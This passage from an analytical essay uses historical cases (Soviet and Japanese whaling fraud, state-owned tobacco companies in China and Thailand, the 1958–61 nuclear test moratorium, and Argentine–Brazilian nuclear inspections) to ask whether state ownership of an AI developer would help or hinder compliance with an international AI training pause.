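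State ownership may also have made the cheating harder to recognise. The Soviet Union ran four Antarctic fleets when two could have caught its whole quota. A private company would have had to explain the resulting losses to its shareholders. Ivashchenko and Clapham think other governments may have attributed the extra ships to the peculiarities of the Soviet economy. It is still unclear whether the industry made money. Some internal reports describe the new fleets as profitable in the 1960s, but an article in Inverse casts doubt on whether Soviet whaling ever was. The plan rewarded output whether or not whaling was profitable, so a government that owns an AI developer might resist a pause even if the developer loses money.

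### Falsification by Japan's private fleets

Japan's whaling companies were private, and they falsified records too. The best evidence comes from sperm whales. Whalers could not legally kill any shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares the true records of one Soviet fleet in the Southern Hemisphere with the lengths that Japan reported to the commission. Before 1972, 153 of the 5,536 females that the Soviet fleet killed (2.8 per cent) were long enough. Japan reported that 5,686 of its 5,799 females (98 per cent) were, and most of the reported lengths fell between 11.6 and 12 metres.

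Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, found the same pattern in the North Pacific. In 1968 and 1969, Japan reported 97.3 per cent of the females it caught as legal, compared with 6.6 per cent in the true Soviet records. The gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by Japanese gunners being better at picking out large whales. Reed (2015), in *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*, reports that for part of August 1969, Japan claimed 30 times as many legal females as a Soviet fleet hunting in the same area.

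Japanese crews also had a financial reason to cheat, because their employers paid larger bonuses for larger whales. Catchers sometimes killed several whales and delivered only the biggest to the factory ship. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate of several hundred unreported whales per fleet, which would mean perhaps thousands for the whole industry. Whalers in both countries earned more by breaking the rules, and nobody independent was checking, so ownership does not explain why they cheated.

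Private ownership also created problems. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis registered his factory ship, the Olympic Challenger, in Panama and ran it through a company in Uruguay, which had not joined the convention. Governments also fought hard for their private whaling companies. The Netherlands held up the agreement on national shares over a few dozen units, then failed to catch the share it had won.

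State ownership seems to have made the cheating larger and better organised. The known Soviet total is far higher than the estimates for Japan, and Ivashchenko and colleagues found no sign that senior Japanese officials had authorised a comparable plan. This contrast may partly reflect differences in the available evidence, because researchers have had access to secret Soviet reports but not to equivalent records from Japan's ocean-going fleets.

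State ownership also meant that Soviet inspectors worked for the organisation they inspected. Separating the inspectors from that organisation would have helped, but probably not enough. Japanese whalers worked for private companies, and the convention required inspectors on their ships too, but the false whale lengths still reached the commission.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of state ownership from the effects of dictatorship and a censored press, because the Soviet Union had all three. The Soviet government hid a biological weapons programme too. A state-owned fleet from a country with independent courts and newspapers would be a better test of ownership, but none of the main whaling nations had such a fleet.

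### The observers of 1972

Norway first proposed putting foreign observers on whaling ships in the mid-1950s, but the commission took about 17 years to do it. A secret Soviet report from the 1961–62 season warned that observers might arrive soon, and noted that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules.

The Soviet delegation repeatedly found reasons to delay an observer scheme. It first refused to discuss observers while some whaling countries were outside the convention, and later insisted that any observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries. Then it demanded a new division of the catch. Japan also often contributed to the delay, as did the temporary withdrawal of Norway and the Netherlands from the convention and the slow process of amending the rules. The commission accepted a scheme in 1971, and observers started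 work in 1972.

Under the agreed arrangement, Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, and some of its observers ignored violations. The arrangement might have worked well between rivals. Soviet officers sometimes distracted other observers by inviting them to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew cut up a whale, which took only about half an hour. Each country also had false records of its own to protect, which probably weakened the monitoring further.

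Illegal catches fell sharply after 1972, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. In the 1964–65 season, Soviet fleets killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales in the Antarctic, all protected by then. In the first year of the scheme, they illegally killed at least 17 blue whales, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. That would be a fall of about 98 per cent for this species, but 17 is a minimum, and there were probably fewer blue whales left to kill.

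Other Soviet figures make the observers' effect uncertain. In 1971–72, the last season without observers, three Soviet fleets took about 2,134 units in the Antarctic, more than twice their quota. This was a fifth less than three years earlier, so catches might have kept falling without observers. The largest gap in the evidence concerns minke whales. The Soviet Union failed to report almost 33,000 that it killed in the Antarctic, and Ivashchenko and Clapham's totals do not show how many of these it killed after 1972. If it killed most of them after 1972, the observers achieved much less than the blue whale figures suggest.

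Japan's figures also changed greatly, with females longer than 11.5 metres falling from nearly all of the reported Southern Hemisphere catch to 9.1 per cent once the observers were aboard. The commission also lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres at some point, which would have given crews less reason to exaggerate. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that large-scale Soviet violations stopped in 1972, but that some false reporting continued for a few more years. Clapham writes that false reporting continued "well after" the observer scheme began, with the observers' complicity.

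The Soviet government controlled its whaling fleets but did not make them comply with the treaty, because the ministry in charge wanted output. The case is a poor guide to how easily a state could hide a decision to break an AI pause agreement. Whalers worked far out at sea and could destroy the evidence within an hour, and outsiders saw the clearest sign of the violations only when the whales disappeared. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks between 1959 and 1961, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close because so few were left. A frontier training run takes months, so inspectors who were allowed inside a data centre would have far more time to find a violation.

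## The tobacco treaty: governments that own cigarette makers

China owns the world's largest cigarette maker and has fallen short of the tobacco treaty by letting the company help write and apply the rules. It has done this mostly in the open, whereas Soviet whalers broke their treaty in secret. Thailand also owns a cigarette maker but has kept it out of writing and applying the rules. Comparing the two countries helps show whether ownership itself makes a government resist a treaty, or whether it matters more who inside the government is in charge.

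### What the treaty asks

Negotiators agreed the text of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. It requires governments to put health warnings on cigarette packets, ban smoking in indoor public places, ban advertising and stop companies from marketing some cigarettes as healthier than others. It only recommends higher tobacco taxes and has no real means of punishing countries that don't comply, according to *How China became addicted to its tobacco monopoly*, an investigation by the health news outlet The Examination.

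Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". It was a response to decades of lobbying by private companies. But at least 18 governments own part of a tobacco company, and those companies make more than half of the world's cigarettes, according to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025). The Pulitzer Center (2023) counted 18 governments that held at least 10 per cent of a company, including 11 majority owners. Nearly all of them have joined the treaty, so they must protect their health policies from companies they wholly or partly own.

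Guidelines from 2008 address this by recommending that governments treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other, separate the people who set health policy from those who manage the company, and keep the company's staff out of delegations to treaty meetings. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow a government to keep its investment as long as this does not prevent it from fully carrying out the treaty.

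*Behind a smokescreen* (Malan, 2020) calls that last condition circular, because carrying out the treaty fully includes protecting policy from the industry's vested interests, and a government with an investment in the industry has such an interest. The report behind the article was commissioned by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which is funded by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International. Malan's point about the wording holds regardless of who paid for it, but a private cigarette maker benefits when criticism shifts to its state-owned competitors.

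Governments that own no tobacco company still earn money from smoking through taxes. Japan, which must by law keep at least a third of Japan Tobacco, earns much more from these taxes than from its shares. In the 2018 fiscal year, the company contributed more than 864 billion yen in tobacco taxes and paid the government about 100 billion yen in dividends, according to Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*. Japan would still collect the taxes if it sold every share, so ownership adds only modestly to what it would lose if people stopped smoking. The earlier formula for willingness includes this effect of taxation.

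### Conflict or opportunity

Public health researchers disagree about how state ownership affects tobacco policy, and Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) set out three views. Some people think the conflict of interest is permanent, and that a government should sell its cigarette company because profiting from cigarettes will make it slow to discourage smoking. Others think the harm depends on how the government is organised, and is worst where one ministry both runs the company and carries out the treaty. A smaller group sees an opportunity, because a government that controls the supply of cigarettes could order its company to sell fewer, or even to work towards closing down. Hogg, Hill and Collin preferred separating the two jobs to selling the company, and wanted more research on the opportunity.

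That opportunity is the closest parallel in tobacco policy to the claim that a state can simply order an AI developer it owns to halt. There are few examples of a government taking it. In 2007 Vietnam capped the amount of tobacco leaf farmers could grow for domestic use, but it was also investing heavily in production and committed itself to exporting any surplus.

State alcohol monopolies are better examples. Those in Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden limit the number of shops, shorten opening hours and offer no discounts, and The Examination reports that people credit them with keeping drinking well below the European Union average. But their main purpose is to reduce harm, so they are weaker evidence about a government that owns a company for income or prestige, as a government with an AI developer might.

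Angela Pratt, who worked for the World Health Organization in Beijing, published a reply titled *Can state ownership of the tobacco industry really advance tobacco control?* She called the analysis thought-provoking and agreed that researchers had neglected state-owned companies. The journal Tobacco Control had published three articles on China's company and about 70 on Philip Morris, although the Chinese company had three times the market share. But she also noted that the idea of using the industry to reduce smoking departs far from the treaty, which assumes that the industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled.

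### China: the company as its own regulator

China National Tobacco Corporation, usually called China Tobacco, makes nearly half the world's cigarettes. Its regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, is a separate body on paper, but The Examination found that the two have the same leaders, staff and headquarters.

The company began to influence the treaty during the negotiations. Its executives joined the Chinese delegation in 2001, and a company team sent the government 128 recommendations. The government adopted 51 of them in its negotiating position, according to a book the company published in 2006. At least two are reflected in the final text, including one that spares tobacco companies from telling the public how much they spend on advertising.

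Company staff then helped proofread the Chinese translation. A translation service hired by The Examination and its partners found 68 places where the English text has "shall" and the Chinese has the weaker "should". Both versions are equally authoritative in international law. A pause agreement would also have technical wording, such as the definition of a training run, and a government would naturally ask the engineers at its own developer to check it.

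China signed the treaty in November 2003 and set up a committee to carry it out. China Tobacco and the industry ministry that oversees it both got seats, and the ministry chaired the committee until 2018. The health ministry had one seat. China Tobacco employees have continued to attend treaty meetings as members of the Chinese delegation, which the treaty's guidelines advise against.

These positions gave the company a veto. In 2014 the government published a draft law to ban smoking in indoor public places nationwide and require large picture warnings. Every ministry had to agree, and China Tobacco and the industry ministry refused. Campaigners turned to individual cities instead. When the city of Xining passed a full ban in 2020, the company dismissed its most senior executive there as a warning to others, according to two people in Chinese public health. By 2023 smoke-free laws that met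 the treaty's standard covered 16 per cent of the population, against a government target of 30 per cent by 2022.

The company also controls the warnings on its own packets, and the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index (2025) reports that they are still text-only. When the government raised cigarette taxes in the first years of the treaty, the company absorbed the increase instead of raising retail prices, so smokers had no new reason to quit.

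In 2022 the company's profits and taxes brought the central government 1.44 trillion yuan, about 7 per cent of its revenue and nearly as much as the defence budget. In a report released in about 2013, researchers at the Communist Party's own training school blamed this money for the slow progress. They recommended ending the monopoly and separating the company from its regulator.

But less smoking need not mean less revenue. The government raised cigarette taxes again early in Xi Jinping's presidency. This time retail prices rose by an average of 11 per cent and sales fell by nearly 8 per cent. Smokers therefore probably spent about 2 per cent more on cigarettes in total (1.11 × 0.92 ≈ 1.02), while the company had fewer to make. The state could probably have kept raising prices without losing money. It did not do so consistently, and sales have grown every year since 2019.

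Revenue therefore probably does not fully explain China's record. The company and the local governments and farmers who depend on it have their own reasons to want high sales, and they may defend those sales even when the treasury would do just as well with fewer. A pause would be harder to accept than a tobacco tax in one respect, because a tax raises money from the activity it discourages, while a government earns nothing from a training run it has forbidden.

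### Thailand: a company outside the room

Thailand's state monopoly was the country's only legal seller of manufactured cigarettes from 1939 to 1991. American companies then won access to the market with help from the US government and a trade ruling against Thailand. *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand* (Charoenca, Mock and colleagues, 2012) describes how public resentment of this pressure helped Thai campaigners win two strong tobacco laws in 1992 and a higher cigarette tax in 1993. By then the government had decided to exclude all tobacco companies, including its own, from health policymaking.

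The company, now called the Tobacco Authority of Thailand, belongs to the finance ministry. The health ministry chairs the committee that sets tobacco policy, and by law no committee member may come from an agency with a potential conflict of interest.

| | China | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry over the company | Industry | Finance |
| Tobacco policy committee | Includes the company; industry ministry chaired it until 2018 | Excludes the company; health ministry chairs it |
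| Taxes | Company absorbed the first rise under the treaty; a later one raised prices by 11% | Several rises since 1993 |
| Warnings | Text only, to the company's own standards | Pictures, on packets without branding |
| Sales | Rising every year since 2019 | State company's sales halved, 2013–2022 |

Thailand also funds opponents of smoking. Since 2001 a 2 per cent surcharge on tobacco and alcohol taxes has paid for a health promotion fund. Charoenca and colleagues put its revenue at about $100 million a year, of which roughly a tenth went to tobacco control. The fund refuses to work with organisations that take money from international tobacco companies. China Tobacco, by contrast, pays for kindergartens and clinics in the regions where farmers grow its tobacco, which gives people who might oppose it reasons to support it.

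The share of Thai men who smoke fell from 59.3 per cent to 45.6 per cent between 1991 and 2009. The state company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022, according to figures from the market research firm Euromonitor that The Examination cites. Competition may explain some of that fall, since the company had been losing customers to Philip Morris for years. Its market share dropped from 99.4 per cent in 1990 to 75.4 per cent in 2007. But the whole Thai market is also shrinking, so competition is unlikely to explain all of it.

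Even Thailand has not fully separated ownership from regulation. *Addressing tobacco industry influence in tobacco-growing countries* explains that the finance ministry both owns the tobacco company and governs the licensing, manufacture and sale of tobacco. Thailand removed only the health rules from the ministry's control, and that seems to have been enough for the government to pass measures that hurt its own company.

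Other differences between the countries could explain part of the contrast. Without a comparable figure for the Thai company's share of public revenue, it is hard to rule out that Thailand had less to lose. Thai campaigners could organise openly and had unpopular foreign companies to campaign against. In China, criticising the company publicly has become much riskier since 2017. The tax rise under Xi also shows that a determined leader can overrule the company even while it sits on the committee. Still, the 2014 veto is fairly direct evidence that how the government was organised mattered, because the company and its ministry used their formal positions to stop a law that health officials wanted.

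### What happened when governments sold their companies

The evidence suggests that selling a state-owned cigarette company usually makes it harder to reduce smoking, so state ownership is probably not the main obstacle. In a 2011 literature review, Gilmore, Fooks and McKee concluded that privatisation brings more marketing, better distribution and lower prices, and that more people smoke and start younger as a result. They also found that private owners lobby hard against tobacco laws and sometimes get existing ones overturned. The review's listed funders include health charities and the US National Cancer Institute, but no tobacco company.

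Much of the evidence comes from the former Soviet Union, where many governments sold their cigarette factories to international companies in the 1990s. Researchers have studied what followed using investment and consumption figures, surveys of smokers and the companies' internal documents. Gilmore, McKee and Collin (2007), in *The invisible hand*, used internal documents to examine British American Tobacco's conduct in Uzbekistan, where the company had got tobacco control legislation reversed. The International Monetary Fund made privatisation a condition of some of its loans. Gilmore, Fooks and McKee (2009), in *The International Monetary Fund and tobacco*, argue that this increased smoking in the borrowing countries.

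None of these studies could assign privatisation at random. The sales came with foreign investment and new advertising while the communist economy was collapsing, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in smoking the change of owner caused. Internal documents are good evidence of what a company tried to do, but they cannot show how many people would have smoked if the state had kept the factories. The Examination notes that consumption boomed in several countries that had sold their monopolies without effective tobacco laws. The result might have been different in a country with strong laws.

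State-owned companies may also have sold fewer cigarettes because they were worse at selling them. An inefficient state-owned AI developer might similarly train frontier models more slowly than a private one, but that would not make its government more willing to stop the training. Some state companies are also good at selling. China Tobacco increased its production by an average of 82 billion cigarettes a year in the six years after the treaty took effect in China.

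For AI, the privatisation studies are mainly a warning about selling state-owned developers. A government that sold its developer to escape a conflict of interest would soon face a private company that had the same reasons to oppose a pause and might lobby more effectively.

### Comparisons across many countries

A comparison of how well state owners and other governments carry out the treaty would be better evidence than two countries or a set of privatisations, but no sound one seems to exist. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest. It compared 30 countries using an index of industry interference from 0 to 100 and a score from 6 to 29 for the strength of each country's tobacco policies. A 10-point increase in interference was associated with a policy score about 0.9 points lower.

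Lee and colleagues expected to find more interference in countries with state-owned tobacco companies but found no significant difference. They suggest that a monopoly may have less reason to advertise aggressively, or that there were too few such countries to reveal a difference. The small number is a serious problem, because even a large effect of ownership could have gone unnoticed. The index is also an awkward measure of ownership's effect, because a company that belongs to the government has less need to lobby it.

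*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked the laws and official reports of a much larger sample, 155 countries, against the guidelines for Article 5.3. It found that governments had carried out only 16 per cent of the recommendations reviewed. The review left out the three recommendations about state-owned companies, so its scores cannot show whether governments that own tobacco companies do worse. The low average does show that governments without a tobacco company often ignore the guidelines too.

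According to The FINANCIAL, Malan's report claims that health policies do not clearly differ between countries with and without significant state ownership. This may be true, but it needs independent confirmation because of who paid for the report.

Cases from individual countries suggest that state ownership can cause delay. Ethiopia signed the treaty in 2004, and its parliament took 11 years to pass the ratification bill. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia pre- and post-ratification* lists the state's ownership of the country's only tobacco producer among the causes, along with a lack of political commitment. Smaller holdings may cause similar problems. Bangladesh's government owns part of a tobacco company, and Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2022), in *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’*, describe how a draft guideline on Article 5.3 stalled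 there amid close relationships between officials and the industry. They relied on interviews, which can help explain a delay but cannot show whether governments that own tobacco companies are generally slower than others.

### Separating the owner from the rule-maker

The best-supported lesson for a pause is that a ministry that runs a state-owned AI developer should not also enforce the pause at home or negotiate it abroad. Nor should it have a veto over the agencies that do. The Soviet whaling inspectors, who worked for the ministry that ran the fleets, had the same conflict of interest as China Tobacco.

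Combining the roles of manufacturer and regulator can also harm private competitors. In 2021 China Tobacco gained the power to regulate electronic cigarettes, a market that private companies dominate. The following year it banned fruit-flavoured vaping products, but fruit-flavoured cigarettes stayed on sale. A state-owned AI developer with similar powers could enforce a pause strictly against private companies while interpreting the rules generously for itself.

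Separation would do much less to convince a foreign rival that a state was keeping to an AI pause. The tobacco treaty only requires each country to adopt rules at home, and cheating brings no military advantage. Foreigners can buy a packet and read the warning, so other parties have had little need to send inspectors or worry about secret breaches.

During a pause, a rival would want to know whether the regulator could refuse an order from the leader who also controls the developer. Ray Yip, who once ran the Gates Foundation's work in China, told The Examination that only Xi could restrain China Tobacco. A leader with that much authority could put an AI developer under an independent regulator and later tell the regulator to ignore violations. Thailand's rules can keep a company's managers off a committee, but a rival that feared a deliberate breach would probably want its own inspectors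 in the data centre.

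## Nuclear programmes: the 1958–61 test moratorium and the Argentina–Brazil accord

In the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the 1991 accord between Argentina and Brazil, states had to convince military rivals, which Thailand did not have to do with the rules for its cigarette company. The states owned everything the agreements restricted. These agreements are the best historical evidence that state control makes it easier to stop, though one leader's order also ended the moratorium, which had no treaty behind it.

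### How three governments stopped testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that other countries saw Americans as warmongers, and thought a halt to testing would improve America's image.

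On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it was stopping its tests, and it asked the others to do the same. The timing was convenient for the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series while the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviet statement added "in small type" that testing might resume if the American series went ahead. The American series went ahead, and that autumn Western monitors counted four Soviet explosions north of the Arctic Circle. Time's *the atom tumult fallout* reported that Moscow radio said the Soviet Union had been forced to resume.

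By then a wider halt was close. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva over the summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain joined after Eisenhower agreed to share information about American weapon designs. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October.

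The Soviet Union stopped testing slightly late. On 7 November, Eisenhower protested that Soviet tests had continued after the talks opened (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The United States kept to its own halt anyway, and the Soviet tests soon ended, although none of the 170 monitoring posts had been built.

The promises behind the halt weakened over time. Time reported that in 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw nuclear weapons development. He then announced, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, that the suspension would lapse at the end of the year. The United States would be free to test again, but would give notice first and continue its laboratory research on weapons.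 The country did not test for another 20 months. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had meanwhile promised not to be the first to resume.

State ownership helps explain how the halt could begin so quickly. The governments owned the bombs and test sites, so they could stop without passing a law or compensating a company. But they had also owned them throughout the previous decade of testing, so ownership doesn't explain why they became willing to stop. Public fear of fallout is a better explanation. American officials also thought a halt would preserve their lead. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in March 1958 that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year.

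### The French exception

France took no part in the talks and had not promised to stop testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and carried out three more tests there before the moratorium ended. This put the Soviet Union in an awkward position, because a member of the Western alliance was testing while the Soviets were not.

The Soviet government used the French tests to justify its own. In October 1961 Moscow radio claimed that the United States had collected nuclear information from France during the moratorium, according to *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The claim came a month after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, so it may have been an excuse. Still, Washington could not order France to stop, and a rival could not be sure that the allies were not sharing results.

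An AI pause between the United States and China could have the same problem if a developer in an allied country continued to train frontier models. State ownership would help only if the owning government had joined the agreement.

### The lobby inside the government

The strongest American opponents of a test ban were part of the government or funded by it. They included the Atomic Energy Commission, the military, and the scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the University of California ran for the commission. None of them had shareholders, but they had budgets, careers and unfinished weapon designs to protect, and many sincerely believed a ban would endanger the country.

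Edward Teller, Livermore's director, tried to prevent the moratorium by having the Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman, John McCone, press Eisenhower to reject it. McCone did not want a confrontation and asked his predecessor, Lewis Strauss, to go instead. When Strauss met the president on 20 August 1958, Eisenhower told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Two days later, Eisenhower announced the American offer to suspend testing.

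The opponents had more success with technical arguments. Teller said that a country could muffle an underground test, and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how. If a bomb exploded inside a large enough cavity, much less of its energy would reach the surrounding rock, and a 100-kiloton test might produce a signal as weak as that of a half-kiloton test. Hiding even a 10-kiloton test would require a cavity of about a million cubic metres, costing two to four million dollars. A scientific panel doubted that this was practical but could find no error in the theory.

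The US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests made verification look harder than it was by overestimating how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, each of which inspectors might confuse with an explosion. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, using these figures, warned him that a series of small tests would probably go unnoticed unless the United States inspected about 1,715 tremors a year. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figures. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force's work was so secret that the error took several years to discover. Nothing in their account suggests the error was deliberate, but the episode shows the danger of relying only on a government's own secret experts to judge what can be verified.

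Eisenhower could overrule these groups on the moratorium because it needed only his order. A permanent treaty also needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, where conservative Republicans demanded near-perfect verification. By 1963 the Kennedy administration feared that hostile testimony from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, would defeat any treaty. Ownership gave the president power over the laboratories, but they and their allies could still appeal to the legislature, so Putnam's point about domestic consent applies to state-owned programmes as well.

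Moscow may have had a similar lobby. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing. He had an obvious reason to write this if he wanted to look reluctant, but American intelligence analysts also thought that military demands had become a major influence on the decision.

### How the Soviet Union resumed

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to the politicians (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Sakharov then managed the project to build the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested on 30 October at half its full power.

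The physical preparations had started much earlier. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union built an extensive new area for very large tests on that Arctic archipelago during the moratorium, but does not give the month when work began. American intelligence later estimated that precautionary work at test sites had gone on "for many months", but it put the decision to resume in late July, at least two weeks after Khrushchev had told the scientists (*Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*, 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian).

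The preparations took many months, and perhaps more than two years, but the first explosion came less than eight weeks after Khrushchev's order. The huge bomb was ready in under four months, partly because the designers reused a casing from a project abandoned in the 1950s. These preparations did not break the moratorium, which covered only explosions. The Soviet Union then carried out 24 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya between September and November 1961, a pace that suggests how much was ready. This was as many tests as in the whole of 1958, with more than five times the total explosive force.

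Washington had suspected for some time that the Soviet Union was cheating but could not prove it. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told President John F. Kennedy that detecting a small secret test would be a "matter of luck". A panel of scientists that summer could not say whether the Soviet Union had cheated. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the government learned through intelligence channels that Moscow was about to announce the resumption of testing, but so late that it was still drafting a response when the announcement was broadcast on 30 August. The intelligence estimate that mentions months of preparation dates from a week later, so it does not prove that Washington had understood those preparations in advance.

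The explosions themselves were much easier to detect. The first came within two days of the announcement, and acoustic sensors picked it up almost immediately. Time's *Russia* reports that Washington made the test public before Moscow admitted that anything had happened.

The United States had also been preparing to test. In its announcement, the Soviet Union accused it of being about to test underground, which was partly true. In early August Kennedy told his National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", and the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan, which the Office of the Historian's *August 1961* lists among that month's documents. But he had decided in late July to prepare only for tests in 1962 or later, and the Soviet resumption removed his reason to wait.

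| Step | Leader's decision | First effect | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American halt | 22 August 1958 | 31 October 1958 | 70 |
| Soviet resumption | By 10 July 1961 | 1 September 1961 | 53 or more |
| American underground tests | About 5 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | About 10 |
| American atmospheric tests | Announced 2 March 1962 | 25 April 1962 | 54 |

These intervals partly reflect political choices. Eisenhower chose a date that matched the start of the talks, and Kennedy delayed atmospheric tests because he expected them to be unpopular. But each step needed only a leader's decision and a government organisation to carry it out. That authority let governments both stop and resume testing without a law. Sakharov could object, but he complied, as he had no board, shareholders or court to support him.

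This was not unique to dictatorships. Kennedy ordered underground tests after learning of the third Soviet explosion, and the first American test followed about ten days later. But Eisenhower had publicly promised to give notice, and a free press made it harder for an American president to prepare a large test series secretly.

The experience changed what Washington wanted from a treaty. In early 1962, Time's *the atom decision to test* reported that Kennedy would demand inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect tests. The demand was a sensible response, but it would have required far more access than the Soviet Union had ever been willing to give.

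### The 1963 treaty

The talks failed largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union. In 1960 the Americans and British wanted about 20 a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was privately ready to accept five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

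Khrushchev resisted inspections for a reason that closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. He wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear of spying also had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union.

The governments therefore settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. The treaty left out underground tests, the only ones for which the United States had insisted on inspections. The Joint Chiefs accepted it after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

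The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that negotiated it, but France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and both countries tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Underground testing became routine, so the arms race continued through tests that were harder to observe. Compliance with even this limited ban was imperfect, because some underground explosions released radioactive gas that drifted across borders. The National Security Archive (2013) describes how the two superpowers avoided criticising each other publicly over possible breaches. Each had released gas of its own, which probably made it easier to overlook the other's.

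### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil show that countries can go further and allow inspections. In the 1970s both were building nuclear industries under military governments, and neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both also wanted to enrich uranium, or raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant can produce fuel for power stations or, if it runs for longer, material for a bomb.

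Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission, a state body with close ties to the navy, secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. The military government revealed it in November 1983, a few weeks before handing power to the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín.

Brazil had two nuclear programmes. The official one bought reactors from West Germany and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The secret one, known as the parallel programme, had no international inspections. The navy developed centrifuges for enrichment, the army and air force worked on other methods, and some of the programme's money passed through secret bank accounts. At its base in the Cachimbo hills, the air force also dug a deep shaft that looked very much like a nuclear test site.

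The parallel programme complicates the claim that ownership gives a government control. The Brazilian state owned all of it, and the presidents knew about at least the enrichment work. But the legislature and most civilian officials knew little, and the armed forces kept much of their independence after a civilian, José Sarney, became president in 1985. A foreign government making an agreement with Brazil's diplomats at that time could not have been sure that the diplomats knew what the air force was doing.

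The presidents began by visiting each other's most sensitive plants. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Alfonsín privately that Brazil could enrich uranium too before announcing it in September, and in April 1988 he invited Alfonsín to the opening of the navy's enrichment centre at Iperó. These visits verified very little, since the presidents could not measure uranium stocks on a tour, but they made it difficult for either military to argue that its plants were too secret for the other country to see.

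In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, travelled to Cachimbo and threw a shovelful of lime into the shaft to symbolically close it. In July 1991 he and Argentina's Carlos Menem agreed in Guadalajara, Mexico, that their countries would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They gave up even nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which both countries had claimed a right to carry out.

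### How the two countries inspect each other

The agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission. The countries supply equal numbers of inspectors, who mostly work for national nuclear bodies and join the agency for particular missions.

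Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's countries. Each plant keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and reports any changes. The inspectors verify the accounts by counting and weighing containers and taking samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

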